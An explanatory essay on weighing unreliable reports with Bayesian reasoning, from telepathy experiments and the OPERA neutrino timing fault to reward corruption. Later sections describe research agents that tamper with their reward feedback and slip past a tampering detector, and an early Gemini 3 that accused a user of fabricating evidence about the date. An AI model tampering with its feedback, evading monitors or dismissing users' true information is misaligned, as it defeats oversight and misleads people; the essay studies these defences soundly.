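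Even a good record of ordinary events may be a poor guide to the prior probability of a rare one. Millican points out that a believer in miracles can accept everything Hume says about how nature normally behaves and still deny that this shows how often a god intervenes. Similarly, the greenhouse controller can learn a lot about the usual temperature from a thousand quiet nights, but much less about the chance of a fire.

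### Mrs Stewart's guesses

Jaynes applied the same reasoning to a telepathy experiment in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook. Gloria Stewart reportedly made 37,100 guesses at cards, each with a one in five chance of being right. Random guessing would give an average of 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She made 9,410, about 25.8 standard deviations above that average.

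To measure how strongly this counts against chance, compare it with the hypothesis that she had a real ability to guess correctly at the observed rate, f = 9,410/37,100 = 0.2536. With n guesses and a chance rate of p = 0.2, the data favour the ability over chance by a factor of

exp(n × [f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))])

The exponent is about 314, so the factor is about 10¹³⁶. (Using the normal curve would make it more than eight orders of magnitude too large, because the curve is a bad approximation so far from the mean.) A factor this large seems to make any reasonable prior against telepathy irrelevant.

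Jaynes was still not persuaded, because the calculation includes only two hypotheses. The experimenters might have made recording errors or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days, she might have used a small mirror, or someone might have made up the results. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether deliberate or not, and assumes they could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could. The table uses his prior for telepathy, one in ten billion. The prior for deception is invented and probably too low.

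| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood relative to telepathy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, honestly and correctly reported | 0.999 | about 10⁻¹³⁶ | practically 0 |
| Telepathy | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deception or error | 0.001 | 1 | 0.9999999 |

The data make telepathy and deception each about a thousand times as probable as before. The probability of telepathy rises from one in ten billion to one in ten million, and that of deception from one in a thousand to near certainty. Jaynes connected this "resurrection of dead hypotheses" with outliers. The number that was meant to convince the reader gives him a very strong reason to suspect the experimenters, even if he had none before.

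Another 37,100 guesses under the same conditions would make chance even less probable, but deception would still be ten million times as probable as telepathy. An experiment whose results would be hard to fake could help distinguish the two. Diaconis (1978), a statistician, observed that flaws in experiments on extrasensory perception are hard to recognise from the published records, and that the people who found them were often skilled observers who had been in the room. He suggested regularly using magicians and psychologists as observers.

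Jaynes had faced such disbelief himself. He and a colleague developed a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought that other researchers would have believed a claimed improvement of 50 per cent at once, but they found it easier to believe that he was a charlatan than that a new method could be so good. They were wrong, although they had reasoned consistently. Jaynes won them over by giving away the software so that they could test it on their own data.

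*Addendum on Statistical Inference and ESP*, a supplement to a mathematics textbook, objects to applying this method only to experiments one personally finds questionable. It argues that if the method is correct, every statistical paper should state and justify a prior for its conclusion. This demand for consistency is fair, and few papers meet it. But Jaynes's conclusion requires only that deception be much more probable than telepathy, not an exact prior for telepathy. The same comparison would not justify rejecting most published findings, since few of them are as improbable as telepathy.

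### Defying the data

Scientists who reject a result because it contradicts a strong belief often feel obliged to explain what went wrong. Yudkowsky's proposal to "defy the data" lets them reject the result without an explanation. Someone showed him a study in which women undergoing fertility treatment had a 50 per cent success rate if strangers prayed for them and 25 per cent if not. Yudkowsky replied that he was keeping his theory and that the experiment was wrong. He did not accuse anyone of fraud or guess at a flaw, because he thought that would be dismissive. He later heard that the study had been retracted and was probably fraudulent.

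This restraint makes sense because the table's posterior for deception is the sum over perhaps a hundred different mechanisms. A reader can therefore be nearly certain that something went wrong and have almost no idea what. Accusing someone of fraud means claiming that one particular mechanism was at work, which requires evidence for that mechanism.

The proposal also requires an open admission of the conflict and an urgent replication, so that the scientist cannot reject the result without consequences. After the admission, the scientist may not claim that theory and result were compatible all along. Yudkowsky would require the replicators to declare a minimum effect size in advance and to reach a significance level of 0.01, or 0.001 for a kind of claim that has failed before. The OPERA physicists came close to defying their own data when they measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster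 than light.

Once several experiments contradict the theory, its defender has to abandon it or give a specific reason for dismissing them, such as a design flaw or a larger body of failed replications. Earman's formula for independent witnesses supports this, because a second laboratory's result multiplies the odds only if that laboratory would not make the first one's mistakes. Mrs Stewart's 37,100 guesses were a single experiment in this sense. "Several" is still vague, because an agent with a prior of one in ten billion could reasonably reject more experiments than an agent with a prior of one in a thousand.

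An agent can reject a report for conflicting with its beliefs only if it notices the conflict. Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, describes a time when he failed to notice one. Someone in a chat room wrote that a friend had sudden chest pains, and that paramedics had come, told him it was nothing and left. Yudkowsky believed that ambulance crews always take such patients to hospital. But he also remembered doctors staying calm about symptoms that alarmed him, so he decided that the paramedics must have been right, when in fact the friend had made the story up.

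He had treated the report as fact and stretched his model to fit it, even though the fit felt forced. According to the essay, he should have thought, "Either Your Model Is False Or This Story Is Wrong." This advice rules out keeping both by inventing an explanation that the agent would never have predicted, but it doesn't tell the agent which one to reject. A sense of strain is also weak evidence by itself, and people remember the stories that turned out to be false better than the odd ones that turned out to be true.

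### The dogmatism paradox

If a strong belief can justify rejecting one report, it might seem to justify rejecting all future reports against it. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument for this conclusion in a 1972 lecture, intending to show that something must be wrong with it. Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, sets out the steps, which look like this for someone whose bicycle is chained up in the backyard:

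1. I know that my bicycle is in the backyard.
2. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading, meaning that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. I know that step 2 is true.
4. So I know that any evidence against my belief about the bicycle is misleading.
5. If I know that an action has a consequence I want above all to avoid, I should resolve now not to take that action.
6. Above all I want to avoid false beliefs, and accepting evidence against this belief would give me one.
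7. So I should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence me.

It follows that the owner should ignore the police if they phone to say they have found the bicycle on the edge of town, with the owner's address on it. This conclusion is absurd, although each step towards it looks reasonable.

Gilbert Harman, who first published the puzzle in 1973, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The owner may know today that any evidence against his belief would be misleading, but once the police call, he no longer knows where the bicycle is, so he no longer knows that the call is misleading. Roy Sorensen, quoted in *Dogmatism and Dogmatism* (Biro, 2022), describes Harman as denying the "hardiness" of knowledge. If knowledge is hardy, a person knows something only if there is no evidence that would leave him unjustified in believing it.

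In Sorensen's own example, from 1988, he knows where he parked his car, so he also seems to know that if his friend Doug says it isn't there, Doug is wrong. But if Doug does say so, Sorensen loses his reason for believing that conditional. He called this kind of conditional "junk knowledge" because it is useless in the only situation where he might want to use it.

Harman's reply covers what to do after the evidence arrives, but not beforehand. In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow (2024) asks why the owner, while he still knows where his bicycle is, shouldn't take a pill that prevents him from changing his mind, or avoid anyone who might disagree. Salow thinks the argument for the pill relies on a subtly wrong principle of choice. The owner reasons that listening will either make no difference or make him lose a true belief, so he has nothing to gain from it. But if listening does make a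 difference, he has received strong evidence that the bicycle is gone, and on that supposition he has no reason to call the lost belief true.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio raised a different difficulty for Harman in 2014. Some evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge. If the owner still knows where the bicycle is after hearing a vague rumour of thefts, he apparently still knows that the rumour is misleading and may ignore it completely. Yet he should surely become a little less confident. James Simpson (2024) replies that the argument fails at step 4, because knowing something does not always put a person in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading.

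A calculation shows why her difficulty matters for a learning agent. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of something, and then receives ten independent reports, each twice as probable if the belief is false as if it is true. The first report should lower its confidence only to 99.8 per cent, which many people would still call knowledge, but all ten together should lower it to 49 per cent. If the agent dismisses each report on the grounds that it already knows the answer, it will stay 99.9 per cent sure however many reports arrive.

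An agent that reasons only with probabilities never reaches step 1, because it is never entitled to treat a belief as beyond revision. By Good's theorem, it should then welcome free evidence, provided that it trusts itself to update correctly. Salow thinks this solution gives up more than necessary, because it abandons the idea that people can act on what they know. The greenhouse controller hardly needs that idea. But if its designer sets the probability of some event to exactly zero, the paradox is built back into the program, because updating by Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero.

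### How distrust can seal a belief

Rejecting a report also affects how the agent treats the next one. An agent can reasonably trust a visitor less after he says it is snowing in the greenhouse. But if the agent lowers its trust in every source that disagrees with it, each true report can make it more certain of a falsehood.

Suppose a controller assigns a 90 per cent probability to the vents being shut, but they are open. An assistant looks at them and reports that they are open. The controller assigns a 60 per cent probability to the assistant being careful, in which case he is right 80 per cent of the time, and a 40 per cent probability to his being a prankster, in which case he is right only 20 per cent of the time. He looks again several times and always gives the same report. The table shows the probability the controller assigns to the vents being shut under each of two update methods.

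| True reports received | Belief and trust updated together | Belief and trust updated separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| 2 | 86.3% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 99.7% |

In the last column, the controller stores one probability for the vents and another for whether the assistant is careful. His first report that the vents are open makes the controller slightly less sure that they are shut, but it also lowers the probability that he is careful from 60 to 35 per cent. The controller now treats him as more likely to be wrong than right, so it counts his second report that the vents are open as evidence that they are shut. This lowers its estimate of his reliability further, and each later report that the vents are open has the same effect. The error arises because storing the two probabilities separately loses the connection between them, which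 is that if the vents are open, the assistant has been right every time.

The controller in the middle column keeps track of that connection by giving a probability to each combination of vents and assistant. It doesn't become surer of its mistake, but it doesn't correct it either. Its confidence never falls below about 85.7 per cent, because a careful assistant with open vents and a prankster with shut ones explain a long run of identical reports equally well. More reports from him can't settle which explanation is right, but reports from other people can. If ten assistants each reported once, and the controller judged each one's character separately, its confidence would fall to 45 per cent. If it kept a single trust score for all assistants and updated it separately from its belief, ten people reporting once would have the same effect as one man reporting ten times, and the last column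 would apply again.

Erik Olsson studied a similar process in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013). In his simulations, a network of agents tries to answer a yes-or-no question through private inquiry and messages to one another. Each agent has a degree of belief in the answer and a degree of trust in each source. Trust in a source rises when its message fits what the agent already believes and falls when it doesn't. Groups of these agents could polarise even though they followed Bayesian rules. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel later ran simulations with the same kind of agent and found polarisation under a broad range of circumstances. They suggested that the agents, unlike people, can't respond to evidence about the quality of their own reasoning. The assistant example also suggests a simpler fault, since an agent that separates belief from trust after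 each message discards part of what it has learned.

In *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow compared strategies for judging a source. They simulated agents that reasoned optimally except that they might misjudge the quality of their evidence. Some strategies judged a source by whether its statements turned out to be true (outcomes), and others by whether they fitted the agent's current beliefs (expectations). In some conditions the agents reached accurate beliefs despite misjudging their sources, and in others no strategy helped. Judging by outcomes avoids using the disputed belief as the standard, but it requires the agent to find out the truth in at least some cases.

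### A model that rejected the date

Language models face this problem whenever someone gives them information from after their training. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described an early test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the model would not accept that the year was 2025. When he gave it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of trying to trick it and pointed to supposed signs that the material was AI-generated. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on its search tool. Once he switched it on, the model looked up the date and conceded that he was right.

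The reasoning resembles Jaynes's response to Mrs Stewart. If the model assigns almost no probability to the year being 2025, each new document makes a hoax more probable. More documents didn't help because they all came through Karpathy, whereas the search tool gave the model a source he didn't control. The mistake was in the prior. Companies release models months after the training data end, and people use them long after that, so a model should expect the present to be later than anything it has read about and treat a user's mention of an unfamiliar year as ordinary.

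Models also accept reports they should reject. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six leading models of the time more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, along with documents containing altered answers. In cases where the models would otherwise have answered correctly, they adopted the false answer over 60 per cent of the time. They were more likely to adopt it if it was closer to the truth or if they had been unsure of their own answer.

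That is roughly what the Bayesian treatment of outliers recommends, but the models applied it too weakly to resist most of the errors. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that whether a model accepts a document over its own memory also depends on what else it is shown. Models readily accepted a coherent document that contradicted their memory when it was the only one, but strongly favoured a document that agreed with their memory when they received both. A model with this bias could keep an outdated belief even when shown a correction, because old documents that support the belief are usually easy to find.

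## Can an agent check a channel by using it?

To weigh a report, an agent needs some idea of how reliable the source is. It could look at the source's record, but to score the record it has to know the right answers. If it gets those answers from the same source, the score will always be perfect.

### The gauge that always agrees with itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel posed this problem in 2000 with a story about a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has never checked whether it works. On the first day the gauge shows "full", so she believes the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge shows "full", so she concludes that this reading is correct. The next day it shows a quarter full, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this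 kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, because she would have counted ten correct readings even if the needle had moved at random. A perfect score has a probability of 1 whether or not the gauge works, so her probability that it works should not change. The greenhouse controller would make the same mistake if it estimated the air temperature from its thermometer and then took the match between the two as evidence that the thermometer works.

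It is harder to say which of Roxanne's steps was wrong. As *Bootstrapping, evidentialist internalism, and rule circularity* (2013) recounts, Vogel aimed the problem at reliabilism, and Stewart Cohen criticised him for it. Reliabilists hold that a belief can count as knowledge because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know the process is reliable. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* shows that the problem also arises for reliabilist theories of justified belief. Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory that lets a source give knowledge before anyone knows the source is reliable. Suppose a table looks red. If that alone lets you know it is red, you can infer that it isn't a white table under a red lamp, without looking for a lamp.

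One reply is that a source gives knowledge only to someone who already knows it is reliable. This stops Roxanne at her first step, but as *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* points out, it raises the problem of the criterion. Roxanne would need another source to learn that the gauge is reliable, and she would already have to know that this source was reliable too.

Some philosophers accept that Roxanne does gain knowledge, and say that her argument seems bad only because it could never persuade someone who doubts the gauge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* objects that a person may have no doubts about a source and still not know whether it is reliable. Accepting her argument would let that person find out far too easily. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, also finds recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge unsatisfactory.

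Another proposal is that an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have counted against that conclusion. This fits the Bayesian calculation and explains why the ten days were wasted, but it does not explain what entitled Roxanne to believe the gauge on the first day. Cohen later suggested that she could have reasoned before looking at the gauge. If she supposes that it shows "full", she may conclude under that supposition that the tank is full, so she is already justified in thinking that the gauge will be right if it shows "full". Critics answer that a reading can justify a belief only for someone who has seen it. Even if Cohen is right, he has conceded that some trust in a source rests on no evidence about it.

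The encyclopedia concludes that no reply is completely satisfactory. A Bayesian agent makes Cohen's concession explicit by starting with a prior for the channel's reliability. It can then consider how each report should change that prior.

### How one report changes belief and trust

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled an agent that is unsure both of a hypothesis and of the instrument that tests it. In the simplest case, a reliable source always gives the right answer. An unreliable one pays no attention to the truth and gives a positive report at some fixed rate a. If h is the prior of the hypothesis and r is the prior probability that the source is reliable, a positive report gives

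P(reliable | positive report) = hr ÷ [hr + a(1 − r)]

P(hypothesis | positive report) = h[r + a(1 − r)] ÷ [hr + a(1 − r)]

Suppose someone fits an alarm that should light when the greenhouse heater has jammed. The controller assigns a probability of 0.1 to a jam and 0.8 to the alarm being reliable. An unreliable alarm would light half the time. Before the alarm lights, the probability that it is reliable and the heater has jammed is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that it is unreliable and will light is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. When it lights, the probability that it is reliable therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, while the probability of a jam rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

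After the alarm lights, the controller correctly becomes more confident that the heater has jammed and less confident that the alarm is reliable. Trust in the alarm falls because a reliable alarm would light only 10 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 50 per cent. In general, a positive report raises trust in the source if h, the prior probability of the reported event, is greater than a, the probability that an unreliable source gives a positive report, and lowers it if h is less than a. If an unreliable alarm lit only 5 per cent of the time, the same report would raise trust to 0.89 and the probability of a jam to 0.9.

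Unlike Roxanne, the controller has learned something about the alarm from the alarm's own report. It could do so because it already had a belief about the heater that didn't come from the alarm. If Roxanne had remembered driving 300 miles without refuelling, she too would have stopped trusting a gauge that still showed "full". When h equals a, the report doesn't change the controller's trust in the alarm.

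Calibration uses outside knowledge more directly. Suppose the keeper jams the heater on purpose three times, and the alarm lights each time. An unreliable alarm would pass this test one time in eight, so the probability that the alarm is reliable rises from 0.8 to 0.97. If the alarm later lights when the keeper hasn't jammed the heater, the probability of a real jam is 0.88 instead of 0.5. This assumes that the alarm hasn't broken since the test.

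### When agreement is evidence

After the alarm lights once, the controller might wait for it to light again or check a second alarm. How much it learns from either depends on how the alarms fail.

| Evidence | Probability of a jam | Probability that the first alarm is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% |
| One alarm lights | 50% | 44% |
| The same alarm lights twice, and a faulty alarm lights at random each time | 65% | 62% |
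| Two alarms with independent faults both light | 90% | 80% |
| Two alarms light, and any fault would affect both identically | 50% | 44% |

If a second alarm with independent faults also lights, it restores the agent's trust in the first. The probability that both light is 0.81 if the heater has jammed but only 0.01 if it is fine, because both alarms would then have to be unreliable and light by chance. Agreement between sources is evidence that they are reliable when unreliable sources would probably have disagreed.

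Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong readings. If two faulty thermometers gave readings spread evenly and independently over 100 degrees, they would agree to within half a degree only about once in a hundred times. But two DS18B20 chips that the controller reads too early will both show 85 °C. Their agreement is no evidence that the temperature is 85 °C, because reading them too early caused both values. The second alarm in the table's last row also adds no evidence, because anything that falsely set off the first alarm would set off the second too.

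One surprising result of Bovens and Hartmann's model is that repeating a measurement with the same instrument can be stronger evidence than using different instruments. Suppose the controller starts with little trust in any of its alarms (r = 0.3), and a faulty alarm lights only 10 per cent of the time. Two lights from a single alarm raise the probability of a jam from 10 to 83 per cent, while one light from each of two independent alarms raises it only to 76 per cent. A faulty alarm would rarely light twice in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the alarm works.

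The result holds only if a faulty instrument gives a new random reading each time, so it does not apply to lasting faults. An independent source can also have its own errors. When satellites began to show very low ozone over the South Pole, the ground instruments there were wrong.

### The neutrinos that arrived early

OPERA was a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, in a beam from the CERN laboratory 730 km away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The result rested on 16,111 events, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 ns and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 ns, which together put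 it about six standard deviations from zero.

The OPERA physicists had been careful. They knew the distance to within 20 cm, and an error in it would have had to be 18 metres to explain why the neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. Swiss and German metrology institutes had checked the link between the clocks at the two sites, and the team had kept its analysis blind until it finished calibrating. But the result contradicted relativity, and neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies. In CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the collaboration said it had found no instrumental effect that could explain the measurement, and invited others to examine it.

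One suspected source of error was the length of the beam pulses. CERN sent protons at a target in 10.5-microsecond pulses, and nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. The team had therefore compared the overall shape of the proton pulses with the distribution of neutrino arrival times, and a small error in that comparison could have produced a false shift. In October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses only 3 ns long and 524 ns apart, so that the team could match each neutrino to its pulse. The team recorded 20 neutrinos, which arrived 62.1 ns early on average. Scientific American's *Neutrino Experiment Replicates Faster-Than-Light Finding* described the repeat as a boost to confidence.

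The repeat was good evidence against an error in the pulse analysis, but it used the same timing chain as the first run. A satellite receiver on the surface sent a time signal down 8.3 km of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock, which set the time for the sensors. A constant error in that chain would shift both results equally. Suppose a physicist had given a 50 per cent probability to a pulse error, 49.99 per cent to a fault that both runs shared, and 0.01 per cent to faster-than-light neutrinos. The repeat would have doubled the probability of faster-than-light neutrinos to 0.02 per cent, but a shared fault would still have been about 5,000 times as probable.

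The team had also looked for faults by splitting its data and comparing day with night, summer with spring and autumn, and strong pulses with weak ones. It found no significant differences. Such comparisons can expose an error that varies with temperature or beam intensity, but not one that is the same in every group.

The physicists had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and in 2007 with a portable atomic clock, and the two results agreed. When they measured it again in December 2011, the delay was 73.2 ns longer. According to the final version of the paper by Adam and colleagues, a poorly connected optical cable reduced the light reaching the receiver. The receiver's electronics then took longer to reach the voltage that marked the signal's arrival. The master clock ran late by that amount, which made the neutrinos seem early. Reconnecting the cable restored the old delay.

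The team also found that an oscillator in the master clock ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. It was reset every 0.6 seconds and could gain up to 74 ns between resets, so some neutrinos seemed to arrive later than they had. The two faults partly cancelled. Strassler (2012), in *OPERA's Timing Issue Confirmed?*, writes that the team first rechecked its statistics and its use of relativity, and began to examine the timing chain seriously only after the repeat.

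After finding a loose cable in December 2011, the physicists needed a clock that didn't depend on OPERA's fibre to check whether the cable had been loose since 2009. Another detector, LVD, stood about 160 metres away in the same laboratory and had its own timing system. A few of the muons produced by cosmic rays pass horizontally through both detectors, because the rock is thinner in one direction. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared the two clocks using 306 such muons recorded since 2007. OPERA's clock had shifted by 73 ± 9 ns relative to LVD's in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when the team reconnected the cable. The fault appeared after the calibrations of 2006 and 2007, which had been correct, and before the neutrino measurements began.

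The muon comparison used neither the CERN beam nor the distance to CERN, so an error in either could not affect it. But it could reveal only a change in OPERA's clock, not an offset present from the beginning, because the average gap of 616 ns between the two detectors combined the muons' flight time with a constant timing error. Strassler asks why the team didn't make this check before announcing its result, since it had been collecting the muons for years.

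Other detectors tested the neutrino speed directly. In March 2012 ICARUS, which had independent timing, reported that seven neutrinos from the short-pulse beam had travelled at a speed consistent with that of light. In June, CERN announced that four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, had produced results consistent with this. After OPERA corrected for both faults, its main analysis showed neutrinos arriving 6.5 ns early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 ns and a systematic uncertainty of about 8 ns. The 20 short-pulse neutrinos that had seemed 62.1 ns early were now 1.9 ns late, well within the error. The team could keep all 20 because it knew what had gone wrong and by how much.

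### When the channel carries the reward

OPERA's fault did not depend on what the physicists hoped to find. An agent that learns from rewards is in a worse position because it seeks out situations that produce high readings, so it will tend to find any that are falsely high.

The model of Everitt and colleagues makes this precise. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns this into the reward the agent observes:

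R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

The observed reward R̂ may equal the true reward Ṙ in most states. But a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading, even if its owner places little value on its being there. The agent sees only R̂, but Everitt and colleagues measure its failure by its regret, which is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows everything about the environment.

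If any reward function and any corruption function are possible, no agent can do well in the worst case. For every world, there is a second world in which each state's true reward is 1 minus the original, but different corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the second.

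Let M be the best possible total in the first world and m the worst. The best possible total in the mirror world is then t − m, so the agent's regret in the two worlds is

M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more. The worst possible agent in the first world has a regret of M − m, so no agent can guarantee less than half that regret. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. The argument works like the earlier one about two normal curves, where an adversary made two temperatures produce the same readings.

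#### Why averaging over the possibilities does not help

Everitt and colleagues proved that a Bayesian agent can fail almost completely even if it treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as its goal. Such an agent averages over every combination of reward and corruption it considers possible, and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. This failure is possible even when only two states are corrupt and the agent can reach any state and stay there.

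Suppose a robot can work in any of ten rooms, whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It visits them all, decides that the room showing 1 is probably the best, and stays there. That may be a sensible bet, but the robot would observe the same rewards in a world where the room showing 1 has a true reward of 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 has a true reward of 1. In that world, it would make the same choice and earn 0.9 less than it could at every step, forever. Going back to check the rooms wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the robot would see the same ten numbers.

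This does not contradict Good's theorem. The robot's choice may be the best one by its own prior, while the proof concerns the worst world the robot considers possible. But if the robot is in that world, it can never find out, because the only evidence about a room's reward comes from inside that room.

#### Feedback from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues' solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. While in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. The short circuit affects what the robot hears in the shower but not what it hears in the kitchen.

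Suppose at most q states corrupt the feedback that the agent receives there. The agent can learn a state's true reward by observing that reward from a state known to be safe, such as its designers' laboratory. Without a safe state, it needs to observe the reward from at least 2q + 1 states (five if q = 2). At most q of the reports can then be false, so the majority must be right. If the reports are unanimous, q + 1 are enough, since at least one must be true. Once a Bayesian agent can learn every true reward this way, its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

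Ordinary reward learning gives the agent only one viewpoint on each state, so it meets neither condition unless there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations given in a safe place could meet both. They think stories could too, because an agent can hear a story about a state almost anywhere. An agent that learns by watching a person has less protection because it mostly learns about states near the one it is in.

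The guarantee requires that whether a report is false depends on where the agent is, not on what the report is about. If the robot's owner is wrong about showers, the robot will hear the same mistake from all five viewpoints. The extra reports don't help the robot detect the mistake because they share a cause, which is also why the second alarm was useless.

An agent with no second viewpoint can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues studied an agent that picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If good states are common and only one state in a thousand is corrupt, this agent loses at most about 6 per cent of the maximum reward per step. They also simulated agents on a grid with four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed 1 but was worth 0. A standard learning agent earned an average true reward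 of 0.009, while the randomising agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the best randomising agent earned 0.38.

### Asking about actions not taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupled feedback into a practical training method. At each step the agent chooses an action to take and, separately, an action to ask a supervisor about. It learns only from the supervisor's answer.

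Suppose an agent can either work, which its supervisor rates 1, or tamper with the feedback, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering also adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. An ordinary agent sees a rating of 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent tosses one coin to choose its action and a separate coin to choose which action to ask the supervisor to rate. It tampers half the time regardless of what it asks, so the average rating rises by 5 for both questions. The average is 6 when it asks about work and 5 when it asks about tampering. A bonus of any size raises both averages equally, so work's average stays 1 higher.

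Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Agents received feedback through two blocks. The distance between the blocks represented the score, so an agent could change its score by pushing them.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
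| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures are for one of the two learning algorithms tested. With the other, separate questions reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. The detector had worked well on an agent it had not been trained on, but the new agent eventually got round it by moving each block a little at a time. A detector gives the agent a reason to look for whatever the detector misses, while separate questions remove the reward for tampering.

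The cancellation works only if tampering changes the ratings of all questions equally. If an agent could persuade its supervisor to approve of tampering in particular, the bonus would apply to that question and the method would fail. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption break this assumption. They also assume that the supervisor understands the long-term consequences of each action well enough to rate it.

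Other researchers have made the problem easier by changing what can be corrupt. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) assumes that the distribution of the observed reward depends only on the true reward, so two states with the same true reward produce the same pattern of observations. This rules out cases like the shower, where one state's reward is inflated and those of other states with the same true reward are not. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) and the later work of Maity and Mitra limit how often rewards are corrupt instead of where. An agent that returns to the same state many times will then see mostly uncorrupted rewards, and robust averaging can protect it. Averaging doesn't help in the shower because every visit gives the same false reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*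 (2024) studies agents that learn from people's comparisons between two courses of action, and allows each comparison to have its own bias.

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent always knows which state it is in. They left open what happens when the signal it uses to identify its state is corrupt, as when a robot standing in the shower believes it is in the kitchen. They also assumed that each state's true reward and corruption stay the same over time, so that the agent can combine earlier observations with later ones.

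## Telling a fault from a change in the world

An agent can pool its old readings with its new ones only if the thing it measures has stayed the same. The air in a greenhouse, a patient's blood pressure and the angle at which an aircraft's wings meet the air all change. When its readings shift, the agent should keep its old estimate if the cause is a fault and replace it if the thing it measures has really changed.

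### One reading leaves the odds where they were

In this example, the greenhouse has an old heater and an old thermometer. In any one minute, the probability is 0.002 that the air jumps to a new temperature and stays there, 0.01 that the thermometer has a momentary fault, which spoils one reading, and 0.001 that it has a lasting fault, such as getting stuck against a hot pipe. We assume that after any of these events, the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 100-degree range.

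After a long run of readings near 20 °C, the controller reads 35.2 °C. Ordinary noise can't explain this, and the reading is equally probable under the other three explanations.

The posterior odds therefore equal the prior odds, and a change is still a fifth as probable as a momentary fault. Shinohara and colleagues simulated this case by drawing false readings and new levels from the same distribution, so even an agent that knew the true rates of both could not tell them apart when the reading arrived. The odds would shift if the value itself favoured one explanation, as a reading of exactly 85 °C from the DS18B20 chip would favour a fault.

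A minute later the thermometer reads 35.1 °C. Then the keeper brings in another thermometer, which reads 35.0 °C.

| Explanation | Prior | After 35.2 °C | After 35.1 °C as well | After the other thermometer reads 35.0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The air has changed | 0.002 | 15% | 67% | over 99.99% |
| Momentary faults | 0.01 | 77% | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| A lasting fault | 0.001 | 8% | 33% | under 0.01% |

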